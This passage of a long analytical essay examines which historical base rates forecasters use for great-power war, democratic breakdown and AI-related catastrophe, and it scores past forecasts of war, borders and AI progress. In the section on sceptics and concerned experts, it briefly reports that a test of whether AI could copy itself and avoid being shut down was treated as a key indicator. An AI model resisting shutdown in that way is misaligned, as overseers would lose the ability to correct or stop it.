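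The factor of 5.5 therefore applies when the true chance is already known. If people knew that the chance was one in two, they should expect to find eruptions in only about one period in 11, and one half is 5.5 times one eleventh. A forecaster instead estimates the true chance from the observed frequency, which requires no correction. The argument depends on treating a survivor's evidence like that of an outside observer, such as a Martian watching the Earth. Thomas expects some philosophers to dispute a step in that comparison, but the case against a large correction is strong.

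Even a nuclear war that left survivors might have changed history so much that none of today's forecasters would have been born. *Anthropics doesn’t explain why the Cold War stayed Cold* finds a selection effect at least as hard to justify for such a war as for one that might cause extinction. The survivors would have had children, and their own historians would have recorded the war.

The quiet years since 1945 are therefore evidence of lower risk. The blogger Dynomight, in *datasets that change the odds you exist*, concludes that 62 years without a nuclear war should modestly lower estimates of the yearly risk. But a good record does not remove strong reasons to expect danger. Someone who juggles chainsaws for a few months without an accident has learned something about the risk, but too little to call the hobby safe. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in *nuclear war anthropics*, also thinks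 selection effects have probably not distorted the historical record much, although few researchers have studied the question.

### Multiplying the base rate for AI

Once forecasters have a base rate, they can adjust it for AI. The 80,000 Hours profile describes the race to develop AI as a major risk factor for great-power war but gives no number for its effect. Suppose, for illustration, that AI doubles the yearly rate of great-power war for the next ten years.

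| Base rate | Yearly rate | Chance in ten years | Chance if AI doubles the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clare's durable peace | 0.4% | 4% | 8% |
| No war, 1946–2025 | 1.2% | 11% | 22% |
| General wars, past 500 years | 2.0% | 18% | 33% |
| One war (Korea), 1946–2025 | 2.4% | 22% | 39% |
| Siverson and Ward's list, 1816–1945 | 6.9% | 50% | 75% |

Doubling the rate roughly doubles the ten-year chance in the first two rows but raises it only by half in the last, because that chance is already 50 per cent and cannot exceed 100. The last row's chance is about 13 times the first row's before doubling and almost ten times afterwards. Using different baselines can therefore make two forecasts differ far more than disagreeing about whether AI doubles the rate.

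The forecaster also has to avoid counting the same effect twice. Someone might choose the years from 1816 to 1945 because AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, which did not exist then. That choice already raises the yearly rate to nearly three times the postwar figure with Korea included, so the forecaster should not also double the rate to account for weaker deterrence. The factor should cover only effects that the baseline leaves out, such as faster decisions in a crisis.

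Multiplication also assumes that AI makes existing disputes more dangerous in proportion to how dangerous they already are. AI could instead create a new reason for war, such as stopping a rival from gaining a decisive lead. A forecaster would then add that risk to the base rate. If it were 1 percentage point a year, Clare's durable-peace rate would rise from 0.4 to 1.4 per cent and the 500-year rate from 2 to 3 per cent. The chances of war over ten years would be 13 and 26 per cent, a twofold difference, compared with a more than fourfold difference without AI. A larger new risk would make the choice of baseline matter even less.

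## What baselines experts use when they forecast AI-related catastrophe

Forecasters cannot tell from a list of past wars how much AI will change the risk, so they often rely on expert surveys to estimate the change. Respondents usually give a probability and a few reasons, but seldom name the historical period they started from. Researchers can still check which historical records would produce those probabilities.

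### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, has surveyed the same panel about AI roughly once a month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) lists 339 experts, along with superforecasters (people with top accuracy records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. Not everyone answers each time. The panel's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, made up of 97 think-tank researchers, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. Some of the think-tank researchers may study war, but the institute did not recruit historians or conflict scholars as a group.

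The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the survey's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The survey defined a catastrophe as the death within five years of more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of that period. Respondents considered a slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) also gives the experts' answers when no scenario was specified, and the median forecast of four leading AI models that answered similar questions in September.

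| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: AI catastrophe, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts: AI catastrophe, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Experts: AI catastrophe, no scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts: any cause, no scenario | – | 4.2% | 10% |
| Experts: any cause, rapid progress | – | – | 15% |
| AI models: AI catastrophe, no scenario | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
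| AI models: any cause, no scenario | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |

The AI models' probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 was three times the experts', though individual models ranged from 1.5 per cent (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5 per cent (GPT-6 Astra). In July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark, but a benchmark can only score questions whose answers are known, so it is weak evidence of skill at forecasting the year 2100. The models were also trained on a great deal of published writing about AI risk, so their answers are not an independent check on the experts.

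The institute asked about catastrophes "directly caused by AI". If AI shortened decision times in a crisis and the great powers then fought a nuclear war, some respondents would count the deaths under AI and others only under "any cause". The 5 per cent figure may therefore leave out much of AI's contribution to the risk of war.

### Whether any baseline gives these numbers

A tenth of today's population is about 820 million people. Nothing since 1945 has killed a tenth of humanity in five years. The Second World War killed about 3 per cent, including civilians.

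When given no scenario, the experts' median forecasts were a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 5 per cent chance of one caused by AI, which leaves about 5 per cent for other causes. Their forecasts under the rapid scenario also leave 5 per cent. Subtracting medians is inexact, because the median respondent may differ between questions, but the match suggests that most experts held the risk from other causes fairly steady and changed only the AI risk. A 5 per cent risk over 75 years corresponds to about one catastrophe every 1,500 years.

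| Record | Catastrophes counted | Chance of one by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1946–2025, plain frequency | 0 | 0% |
| 1946–2025, Laplace's rule | 0 | 48% |
| Past 1,000 years | 1 | 7% |
| Past 2,000 years | 1 | 4% |
| Wars since 1815, extended along a power law | none this large | 3% |

The only catastrophe in the longer records is the Black Death, which killed at least a third of Europe's people around 1350. The plague may or may not pass the threshold, because it took about seven years and historians know much less about its toll outside Europe. The last row starts from Braumoeller's 13 per cent chance per century of a war whose battle deaths exceed 1 per cent of humanity. On a power law like Clauset's, about 30 per cent of such wars would have battle deaths above 10 per cent. That calculation leaves out civilian deaths and extends the curve well past any war on record.

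The postwar record is no help with this question because it gives the catastrophe a probability of either zero or about 50 per cent, depending on the rule used to estimate it. Only records many centuries long give anything close to the experts' 5 per cent. This does not show that the experts had plagues in mind, since they could have chosen 5 per cent because it sounded suitably small.

There is no long historical record of AI risk, and experts' estimates of it depend on the scenario. Their median estimate of the risk by 2100 is 2 per cent if progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. Replacing the 5 per cent for other causes with the 3 or 7 per cent in the table would change the rapid-progress total from 15 per cent to 13 or 17 per cent. So if AI adds a new danger and does not multiply the old ones, the choice of historical period matters much less for a catastrophe this large than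 for a great-power war.

### Smaller disasters

The panel also estimated the probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put it at 62 per cent, the median superforecaster at 70 per cent and the median member of the public at 35 per cent. The causes that forecasters named most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted weapons.

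Experts and superforecasters put a 50 per cent chance on such an event coming by 2035, and a 25 per cent chance on it coming by 2031, assuming that it happens at all. A constant risk would produce almost the same pattern. If such events began on average once every 25 years from mid-2026, the chance of at least one by 2050 would be 62 per cent, and half of that probability would fall before the end of 2035. The experts' dates imply a steady risk, which is odd given that most of them expect AI to become much more powerful. They may expect safeguards to improve at the same pace, or they may have spread their probability evenly over the years because they had no better basis for a forecast.

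*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports much higher estimates from a Delphi study, in which participants answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The 272 experts judged that, if present trends continue, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each have at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. Harm counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion.

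The LEAP experts' answers imply only about a 16 per cent chance of a catastrophe by 2031 (a quarter of 62 per cent) from all causes together, although 50 deaths were enough to meet their threshold. If the 18 risks in the Delphi study were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 85 per cent. They surely overlap, so the implied chance is lower. The Delphi experts may also have included losses that build up over many incidents, whereas LEAP asked about a single event. People also tend to give higher totals when they judge a risk in parts, because each part brings a different disaster to mind. Because experts have no agreed record of AI disasters to start from, such differences can change an estimate a lot.

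Cybercrime losses are counted every year. Those reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27 per cent a year. At that pace they would reach about $87 billion in 2031. The median expert forecast $46 billion under slow progress and $70 billion under rapid progress. Both forecasts assume slower growth, so the experts seem to have relied less on the recent past than a simple extrapolation does, perhaps because a few years of fast growth seldom last.

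### Democracies that turn authoritarian

The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. When given no scenario, the median expert expected that number to stay about the same until 2040. Under a scenario of rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25 per cent chance that two of the other eight (the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada) would also be classed as authoritarian, and a 5 per cent chance that the total would reach five or more.

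The forecast depends heavily on whether the count starts after 1945 or earlier. Italy, Germany and Japan all lost elected government in the 1920s and 1930s, while the nearest case among the eight countries since 1945 is India's state of emergency of 1975 to 1977. A rough count from 1946 has India's emergency as the only breakdown in about 630 country-years of democracy, which gives about a 2 per cent chance that democracy will break down in two or more of the eight by 2040. A count from 1919 has four breakdowns in about 760 country-years, which gives about 13 per cent. Counting France, which lost its democracy to a German invasion in 1940, would raise that figure further.

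The experts' 25 per cent is about twice the chance calculated from the record since 1919 and more than ten times the chance calculated from the record since 1946, so a forecaster who starts from 1946 has to assume a much larger effect from rapid AI progress to reach the same figure. Both calculations treat the breakdowns as independent, but those between the wars came close together and shared causes such as the Depression. If AI affected all eight countries at once, two breakdowns would be more likely than either calculation implies.

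### The reasons forecasters gave

Panel members also explain their forecasts in writing, and most of the explanations in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the ninth wave concern mechanisms rather than past frequencies. Optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

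Respondents who attributed most catastrophic risk to AI argued that it is becoming part of every path to disaster, so a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. The others thought the dangers that exist without AI were substantial. On the first view, a forecaster should multiply the historical rate of wars and epidemics to account for AI, so any error in that rate also distorts the estimate of AI risk. On the second, the forecaster should add a separate AI risk to the historical rate, which keeps that error out of the AI estimate.

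Precedent played a larger role when the panel forecast whether the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance that this would happen by 2030. Forecasters who expected it later relied on a long pattern in which governments typically regulate how a product is used, not whether its maker may release it. Those who expected it sooner saw one recent event, Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, as a sign that this pattern was about to break.

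In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel also compared AI with older technologies, using the statistician Nate Silver's scale, which ranks credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave a 35 per cent chance that AI would reach level 8 by 2040, 24 per cent for level 9 and 11 per cent for level 10. The average expected level had risen in nine months by 0.20 among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters who answered both times.

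Someone who takes that scale seriously has little reason to treat the years since 1945 as normal, because agriculture and electricity both came earlier. But the scale ranks technologies by the size of their impact, not by how much violence they cause, and no war dataset goes back to the beginning of agriculture.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, think the past is the wrong place to look for the worst risks from advanced AI. They warn of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience, and argue that analysts cannot assign probabilities to disasters nobody has thought of. They propose systematically generating and refining catastrophic scenarios and combining them with numerical estimates. Such scenarios can reveal dangers missing from every dataset, including Cirillo and Taleb's two thousand years of conflicts. They can also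 exaggerate risk, because a detailed story seems more likely than it is. Rao's warning about fixating on troop movements also applies to fixating on a well-written scenario.

### What sceptics and worried experts took as normal

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI, to follow up a larger tournament in 2022. The 11 "concerned" participants were specialists referred by staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The participants spent eight weeks reading, debating and forecasting the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion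 a year, for at least a million years.

The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The concerned group's median was still more than 160 times the sceptics', although both groups could summarise each other's arguments well. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4, not because of the debate.

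Both groups thought powerful AI was likely. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields of work, and the median concerned participant gave 88 per cent. They differed over what usually happens next. The sceptics relied on the assumption that the world changes slowly, which makes sudden human extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species arrived and less intelligent ones died out, as large mammals did on most continents after humans reached them.

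The sceptics' reference class is roughly the whole of recorded history, and the concerned group's is a set of prehistoric extinctions, so neither group was choosing between 1816 and 1945. The sceptics' default of slow change is a good one for most years, but in 1940 it would have been a bad guide to what physicists would build by 1945. In the extinctions, one species spread into the territory of others that had no part in making it, whereas people design AI systems and can test them. The extinction comparison also selects large mammals, while most small ones survived.

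The difference in defaults also appears in the dates. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Their forecasts were closer for a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, which the concerned group put at 40 per cent and the sceptics at 30 per cent. The sceptics thus accepted much of the danger but spread it over centuries, which is consistent with a belief in slow change.

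Evidence available by 2030 was unlikely to settle the disagreement. One of the best tests the researchers found was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would conclude that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the two sides. The sceptics were readier to change their minds after demonstrations than after theoretical arguments, which is consistent with relying on the historical record until it changes.

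### Surveys and crowd forecasts of war

The Atlantic Council's survey asked about war directly, and more than 40 per cent of respondents expected a world war within ten years. The survey defined a world war as a conflict among great powers on several fronts, which is close to what Jack Levy calls a general war. It ran from 14 November to 5 December 2025. According to the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036*, respondents came from the Council's own network and were citizens of 72 countries. About half were Americans, roughly three-quarters were men and a similar share were over 50.

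The share who answered yes shows only how many respondents put the chance of such a war above one half. If every respondent had raised their estimate from 45 to 55 per cent, the share would have gone from zero to 100 per cent. Over the past five centuries, the chance of a general war was about 18 per cent per decade, so a forecaster who relied on that figure would have answered no. The 40 per cent who answered yes must therefore have believed that the present is far more dangerous than either the past five centuries or the postwar period.

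Their answers about where a world war would start also seem to reflect current tensions more than the postwar record. Of those who expected one, 43 per cent thought it would start over Taiwan or in the East or South China Sea, 25 per cent in Eastern Europe and 13 per cent in the Middle East. Markus Garlauskas, a former American intelligence officer for North Korea, points out that only one respondent named the Korean peninsula. The only great-power war since 1945, by the Correlates of War classification, was fought there.

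The share of experts who expected China to try to take Taiwan by force within ten years rose from 50 per cent to 65 and then 70 per cent over three annual surveys. The risk may have risen too, but a historical base rate could not have changed so much in two years.

The respondents' forecasts for China's economy, by contrast, may have relied on an old trend. Most expected it to overtake the US economy by 2036, as many economists did before the pandemic. Josh Lipsky and Jessie Yin of the Atlantic Council respond that, at 2025 growth rates, this would not happen until 2041.

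Crowd forecasts of conflict over Taiwan are far lower. In December 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* showed a consensus probability of 1 per cent, based on 18 forecasts, that China would invade, blockade or attack the main island within six months. If that risk stayed constant, it would add up to 18 per cent over ten years. Because the displayed figure is rounded, the consensus could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent, which would give a ten-year risk of 10 to 26 per cent. The forecasters may also expect the danger to grow in the 2030s, so the two sources do not strictly contradict each other.

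The Council on Foreign Relations, another American think tank, asked experts about conflicts in 2026, and they put the chance of a crisis between China and Taiwan at about 50 per cent. If 17 per cent of such crises became full-scale wars, as in Rao's count of international crises since 1945, the chance of war in 2026 would be about 8 per cent, compared with the roughly 2 per cent a year implied by RAND's forecasters. None of the Taiwan Strait crises since the 1950s has become a full-scale war, so a forecaster who counted only those would come closer to RAND's figure.

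Few forecasters publish the historical record they started from, but the professional forecasters of the prediction platform Metaculus did so in a project on AI and nuclear weapons. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) reports that the forecasters gave a 27 per cent chance that before 2028 Chinese troops would enter foreign or contested territory and fight a clash with at least five deaths. They started from the history of clashes on the Indian border and the wars of the People's Republic, then adjusted for recent events. The People's Republic dates from 1949, so their baseline covered only the postwar period.

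Even the short record since 1949 supports very different forecasts. By a rough count, Chinese forces fought about ten clashes of this size between 1949 and 2022, but only one after 1988, with India in the Galwan Valley in 2020. The whole record gives about a 50 per cent chance of such a clash over the forecast period, and the record since 1989 gives about 15 per cent. The forecasters' 27 per cent is between the two. They also argued at length over whether to count Galwan, because public sources did not establish whether Chinese troops had crossed the line of control. Leaving it out would have reduced the count since 1989 to zero.

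The same forecasters had no past cases to draw on when estimating whether the United States or China would build neural networks into its nuclear command systems by 2028. They reasoned from each country's habits instead, and thought China was more likely to do it because it had fewer old systems to replace. But they gave the United States a 20 per cent chance and China 15 per cent, because the question also required the change to become public by 2038 and they expected China to be more secretive.

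The Cold War may also influence how specialists think about AI and world order. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in July 2026, reports predictions from more than 350 foreign-policy specialists about how AI would develop by 2035. Of these, 43 per cent thought that a binding international treaty would concentrate advanced AI in fewer hands. Brandt, Segal and their co-authors suggest that these respondents were thinking of nuclear arms control, which was meant to limit the number of countries with the bomb.

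### Changing the scenario but not the history

Some researchers ask forecasters for a baseline before mentioning AI. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 1.5 per cent when they assumed that AI language models had gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

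This design separates the estimated effect of AI, a fivefold increase, from the specialists' baseline of 0.3 per cent a year, but it does not show how they arrived at that baseline. Some scientists suspect that the influenza epidemic of 1977 began with a laboratory or vaccine accident. If it did, and if it killed more than 100,000 people, there has been one such epidemic in the 80 years since 1945, or 1.25 per cent a year. That is about four times the specialists' baseline, so a dispute about one past epidemic could change the final forecast almost as much as AI does.

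LEAP's researchers likewise varied the speed of AI progress and left respondents to choose their own historical baseline, so the baseline's effect on these forecasts is inferred from arithmetic, not measured. Researchers could measure it by showing one randomly chosen group the record of great-power wars from 1816 to 1945 and another the record since 1946, then asking both for the chance of such a war by 2036 under the same AI scenario. The base rates alone would give 50 per cent for the first group and 22 per cent for the second. If the groups' answers differed by much less than that, forecasters would be relying mostly on what they already believed about the present.

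## How earlier forecasts of war, borders and AI turned out

It is too early to score today's forecasts of AI-related catastrophe, but researchers have scored older forecasts of war, borders and AI progress. Many of them assumed, explicitly or not, that the recent past would continue, and the scores show when that assumption held.

### Borders and nuclear weapons, 1988 to 2022

The longest test, covering 25 years, is *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023). It scored forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997, the last of which came due in 2022.

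In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates would openly declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters answered the same question for a slightly different list and also judged 40 possible border changes, such as a secession from Sudan or a change to the border between Russia and Ukraine. Four of the 1988 group and 11 of the 1997 group specialized in nuclear weapons, and nine of the 1997 group specialized in borders and secession. The rest were well-educated generalists.

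Respondents spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points. Anyone who thought a risk was closer to zero than to 10 per cent had to enter zero, and 65 per cent of all answers were zero.

Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasters with a rule that always predicts no change. They used the Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. The no-change rule scores 0 when nothing changes and 1 when something does, so its average score is the share of cases that changed.

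| Forecast | Cases that changed | No-change rule | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

Borders changed in 9 of the 40 cases over 25 years. The forecast probabilities of change averaged about three percentage points below the actual rate at both 5 and 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues call only the five-year shortfall significant, although the interval they report for 25 years also excludes zero. The forecasters still had some skill. They gave an average probability of about 40 per cent to the borders that changed within 25 years and 14 per cent to those that did not. Specialists did no better than other forecasters.

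A short baseline would have misled them in the opposite direction. Four of the 40 borders changed in the first five years, and at that rate about 16 would have changed by 2022, almost twice the nine that did. The 23 per cent is also not a base rate for borders in general, because the researchers chose places with a dispute or a separatist movement. None of the nine changes was the conquest of a whole state, which is consistent with the near-disappearance of such conquests since 1945.

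The nuclear weapons forecasts were about six points too high over 25 years. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 and North Korea in 2006, and no other candidate did. Specialists were more accurate on this topic than other forecasters. They gave an average probability of 72 per cent to the changes that happened within 25 years, compared with 52 per cent from the others, and they raised fewer false alarms. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that this is because building a bomb follows well-understood engineering, whereas political science has fewer lasting principles for predicting when borders will change.

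The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years. Nuclear specialists said 11 per cent and the others said 18 per cent. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, with 0.85 against the others' 0.73.

Their answers are rare direct evidence that forecasters' readings of history shape their forecasts. Those who considered nuclear deterrence fragile also thought the Cold War had come closer to nuclear war, and they gave higher probabilities of a future nuclear war at every horizon up to 100 years. They scored worse than the others, but that doesn't show that they misread the Cold War. Even if the true risk had been 5 per cent a year, the chance of 25 years without a nuclear war would have been 28 per cent.

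### RAND's projection of a more peaceful world

In *A More Peaceful World?*, a report for the US Army by the American research organisation RAND, Watts, Frederick and colleagues (2017) forecast how often armed conflict would occur up to 2040. They fitted a model of wars between states to data for 1900 to 2007, and models of conflict within states to data for 1964 to 2009. They then forecast about a dozen causes of conflict, such as income, trade and democracy, and used the models to predict conflict from them.

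RAND projected that wars between states would become rarer, even though its data included both world wars. Most of the causes of such wars had been moving in a peaceful direction for decades, and RAND's main projection assumed that they would continue to. In a model like RAND's, that assumption can matter more than the year in which the data begin.

Conflicts within states became more common between 2012 and 2015. Watts and colleagues expected the spike to be fairly short-lived. They thought it could last several more years but was unlikely to be a "new normal", meaning an increase lasting decades. In 2025, the Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted more state-based conflicts than in any year since 1946. The projection runs to 2040, so the decline could still come, but the spike has already lasted longer than the report suggested.

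The regional forecasts had mixed results. Watts and colleagues expected conflict within states to stay high in the Middle East, and wars in Gaza, Syria and Yemen followed. They expected it to fall considerably in most of sub-Saharan Africa, but two of the deadliest civil wars since then began there, in Ethiopia in 2020 and Sudan in 2023. They named East Asia and Eurasia as the regions of most concern for wars between states, and the largest such war since then broke out in Eurasia.

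They also listed five warning signs that conflict might rise above the projection: recent shifts in power between states, new and important territorial claims, falling trade relative to national income, recent moves towards democracy, and slower economic growth. Several of these appeared before the wars in Ukraine, Ethiopia and Sudan. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and its trade with Ukraine then collapsed. Ethiopia began to open up politically in 2018, and protesters helped bring down Sudan's dictator in 2019. In 2020 the world economy shrank more than in any year since the Second World War.

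The warning signs therefore did better than the main projection, but this comparison includes only wars that happened. A fair test would also count the countries where the same signs appeared and no war followed. There must be many, since most countries had a recession in 2020.

Watts and colleagues tested their projection against four extreme scenarios: a global depression, an aggressive China, widespread state decay and an environmental catastrophe. In many of these projections, conflict did not rise above its level at the time of writing. They warned, however, that their models left out proxy wars and handled shocks without a historical precedent badly, such as rapid advances in robotics and information technology, so the projection is of little use for judging what AI might do.

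### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Most experts who published forecasts did not expect Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation* surveys forecasts, mainly in English, from the months before the invasion. Most of the analysts reasoned that invading would harm Russia so much, through casualties, sanctions and isolation, that its government would not attempt it.

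Those who thought a Russian invasion of Ukraine unlikely were right about the costs. They underestimated how much risk the Russian government would accept and how badly it would misjudge Ukrainian resistance and the Western response. Before the invasion, there was much less evidence of these tendencies than evidence that war would be expensive. The article does not reject cost-benefit reasoning, and its authors admit that they had also thought an invasion unlikely.

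Experts were less sceptical when the question was broad enough to include a limited operation. In a poll of international-relations scholars that opened in December 2021, 56 per cent expected Russia to use force against Ukrainian troops or in new parts of Ukraine within a year, 20 per cent did not, and the rest did not know.

Crowds of forecasters predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine better than most published experts did. The Metaculus forecast first passed 50 per cent on 18 January, according to the forum post *Predicting a global catastrophe*. *Ukraine Warcasting*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post from the first week of the war, gives lower Metaculus figures for the following weeks. It also puts Manifold, a play-money market, at 36 per cent in mid-February. Insight Prediction, a real-money market, stood at 78 per cent on the eve of the invasion, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic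 Monday 3/21/22*.

| Forecast of an invasion | Date in 2022 | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-change rule | any | 0% | 1.00 |
| Metaculus | 31 January | 44% | 0.31 |
| Metaculus | 2 February | 49% | 0.26 |
| Manifold | 14 February | 36% | 0.41 |
| Metaculus | 19 February | 75% | 0.06 |
| Insight Prediction | eve of invasion | 78% | 0.05 |

The scores are only roughly comparable, because the platforms set different deadlines and the later forecasters had seen more evidence. The founder of Insight Prediction was unhappy with its 78 per cent forecast, because Metaculus had at one point been well ahead and experts were by then calling war imminent.

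Rao argues that betting money in prediction markets makes forecasters more careful only if they start from a sensible base rate. For Ukraine, it was hard to choose which past crises to take that rate from. Crises that began with a non-violent military move, such as Russia's massing of troops, escalated 19 per cent of the time. Crises that leaders saw as existential escalated to serious clashes or war 69 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent when leaders saw less at stake. An analyst who thought Vladimir Putin regarded the loss of Ukraine as intolerable could therefore have started at 69 per cent, and one who looked only at the troop movements could have started at 19. Both figures come from the same dataset and the same postwar years, so changing the baseline's starting date would not have settled which to use. Early in February the Metaculus crowd's forecast was about halfway between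 them.

Forecasters who correctly expected Russia to invade Ukraine often misjudged how the war would go. The commentator Richard Hanania put the chance of invasion at 65 per cent when the forecasting site Metaculus gave 49 per cent, but he expected Ukrainian resistance to collapse as Afghanistan's government had. The strategist Edward Luttwak was right that Russia had too few troops to conquer Ukraine, but he wrongly concluded from this that Putin would not invade.

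Forecasters on Metaculus overreacted too. On the first day of the war in Ukraine, they put the chance that Kyiv would fall by April as high as 90 per cent. That fell to 69 per cent by 28 February and, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022), to 14 per cent two weeks later. In mid-March, forecasters also gave a 70 per cent chance that Russia would take at least three of six large cities by June, but it took only two, Kherson and Mariupol.

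Metaculus also asked whether a third world war would begin before 2050, defined as a war that kills ten million people and involves a large share of the world's economy or population. In the two years before Russia invaded Ukraine, the forecast moved between about 7 and 19 per cent, and the invasion raised it only to 20. A 20 per cent chance by 2050 is equivalent to a constant risk of about 0.8 per cent a year. This is somewhat lower than the 1.2 per cent that Laplace's rule gives for great-power war after 80 years without one, as expected, since a great-power war could kill far fewer than ten million people. The forecasters treated the largest war in Europe since 1945 as only slight evidence that a much larger one would follow.

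### Why a no-change rule is hard to beat

Statistical warning systems are also judged against the no-change rule. VIEWS, run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, forecasts deaths from fighting in each country up to three years ahead. In most countries and most months nobody dies in fighting, so repeating last month's figure is nearly always right. The rule makes large errors only when a war starts, escalates or ends, which is when people most need a warning.

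The Political Instability Task Force's model shows that a forecast can give good warning of instability and still score little better than a rule that always predicts no change. The fifth of country-years that the model rated riskiest contained 18 of the 21 onsets of instability, and the no-change rule would have caught none. Yet a forecaster who had used the actual onset rates, 7 per cent in that fifth and 0.3 per cent elsewhere, would have had a Brier score only about 6 per cent better than the no-change rule's, because nearly all the country-years were quiet and the rule was right about all of those. Even this small gain overstates the model's performance, because the rates were calculated from the same outcomes being forecast.

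Based on Siverson and Ward's list, a forecast of no new war between great powers, repeated every year from 1816 to 1945, would have been right at least 93 per cent of the time but would have missed both world wars.

Logarithmic scoring penalises forecasters more heavily than Brier scoring does when they give a low probability to an event that then happens. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1 per cent chance, another gives it 10 per cent, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.98 and 0.81, and their logarithmic scores (the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities) are 4.6 and 2.3. Higher scores are worse under both rules, and a forecast of zero would have an infinite logarithmic score. Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for risks such as nuclear war, where missing a catastrophe is much worse than raising a false alarm.

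### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 superforecasters and experts to answer 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The answers to 38 of the questions were known by 2025, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the scores.

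Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to the results AI systems later achieved on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge across many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
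| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had seen the same pattern in forecasting contests between 2021 and 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, a group of superforecasters underestimated progress on AI tests by the widest margin. By the second year machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

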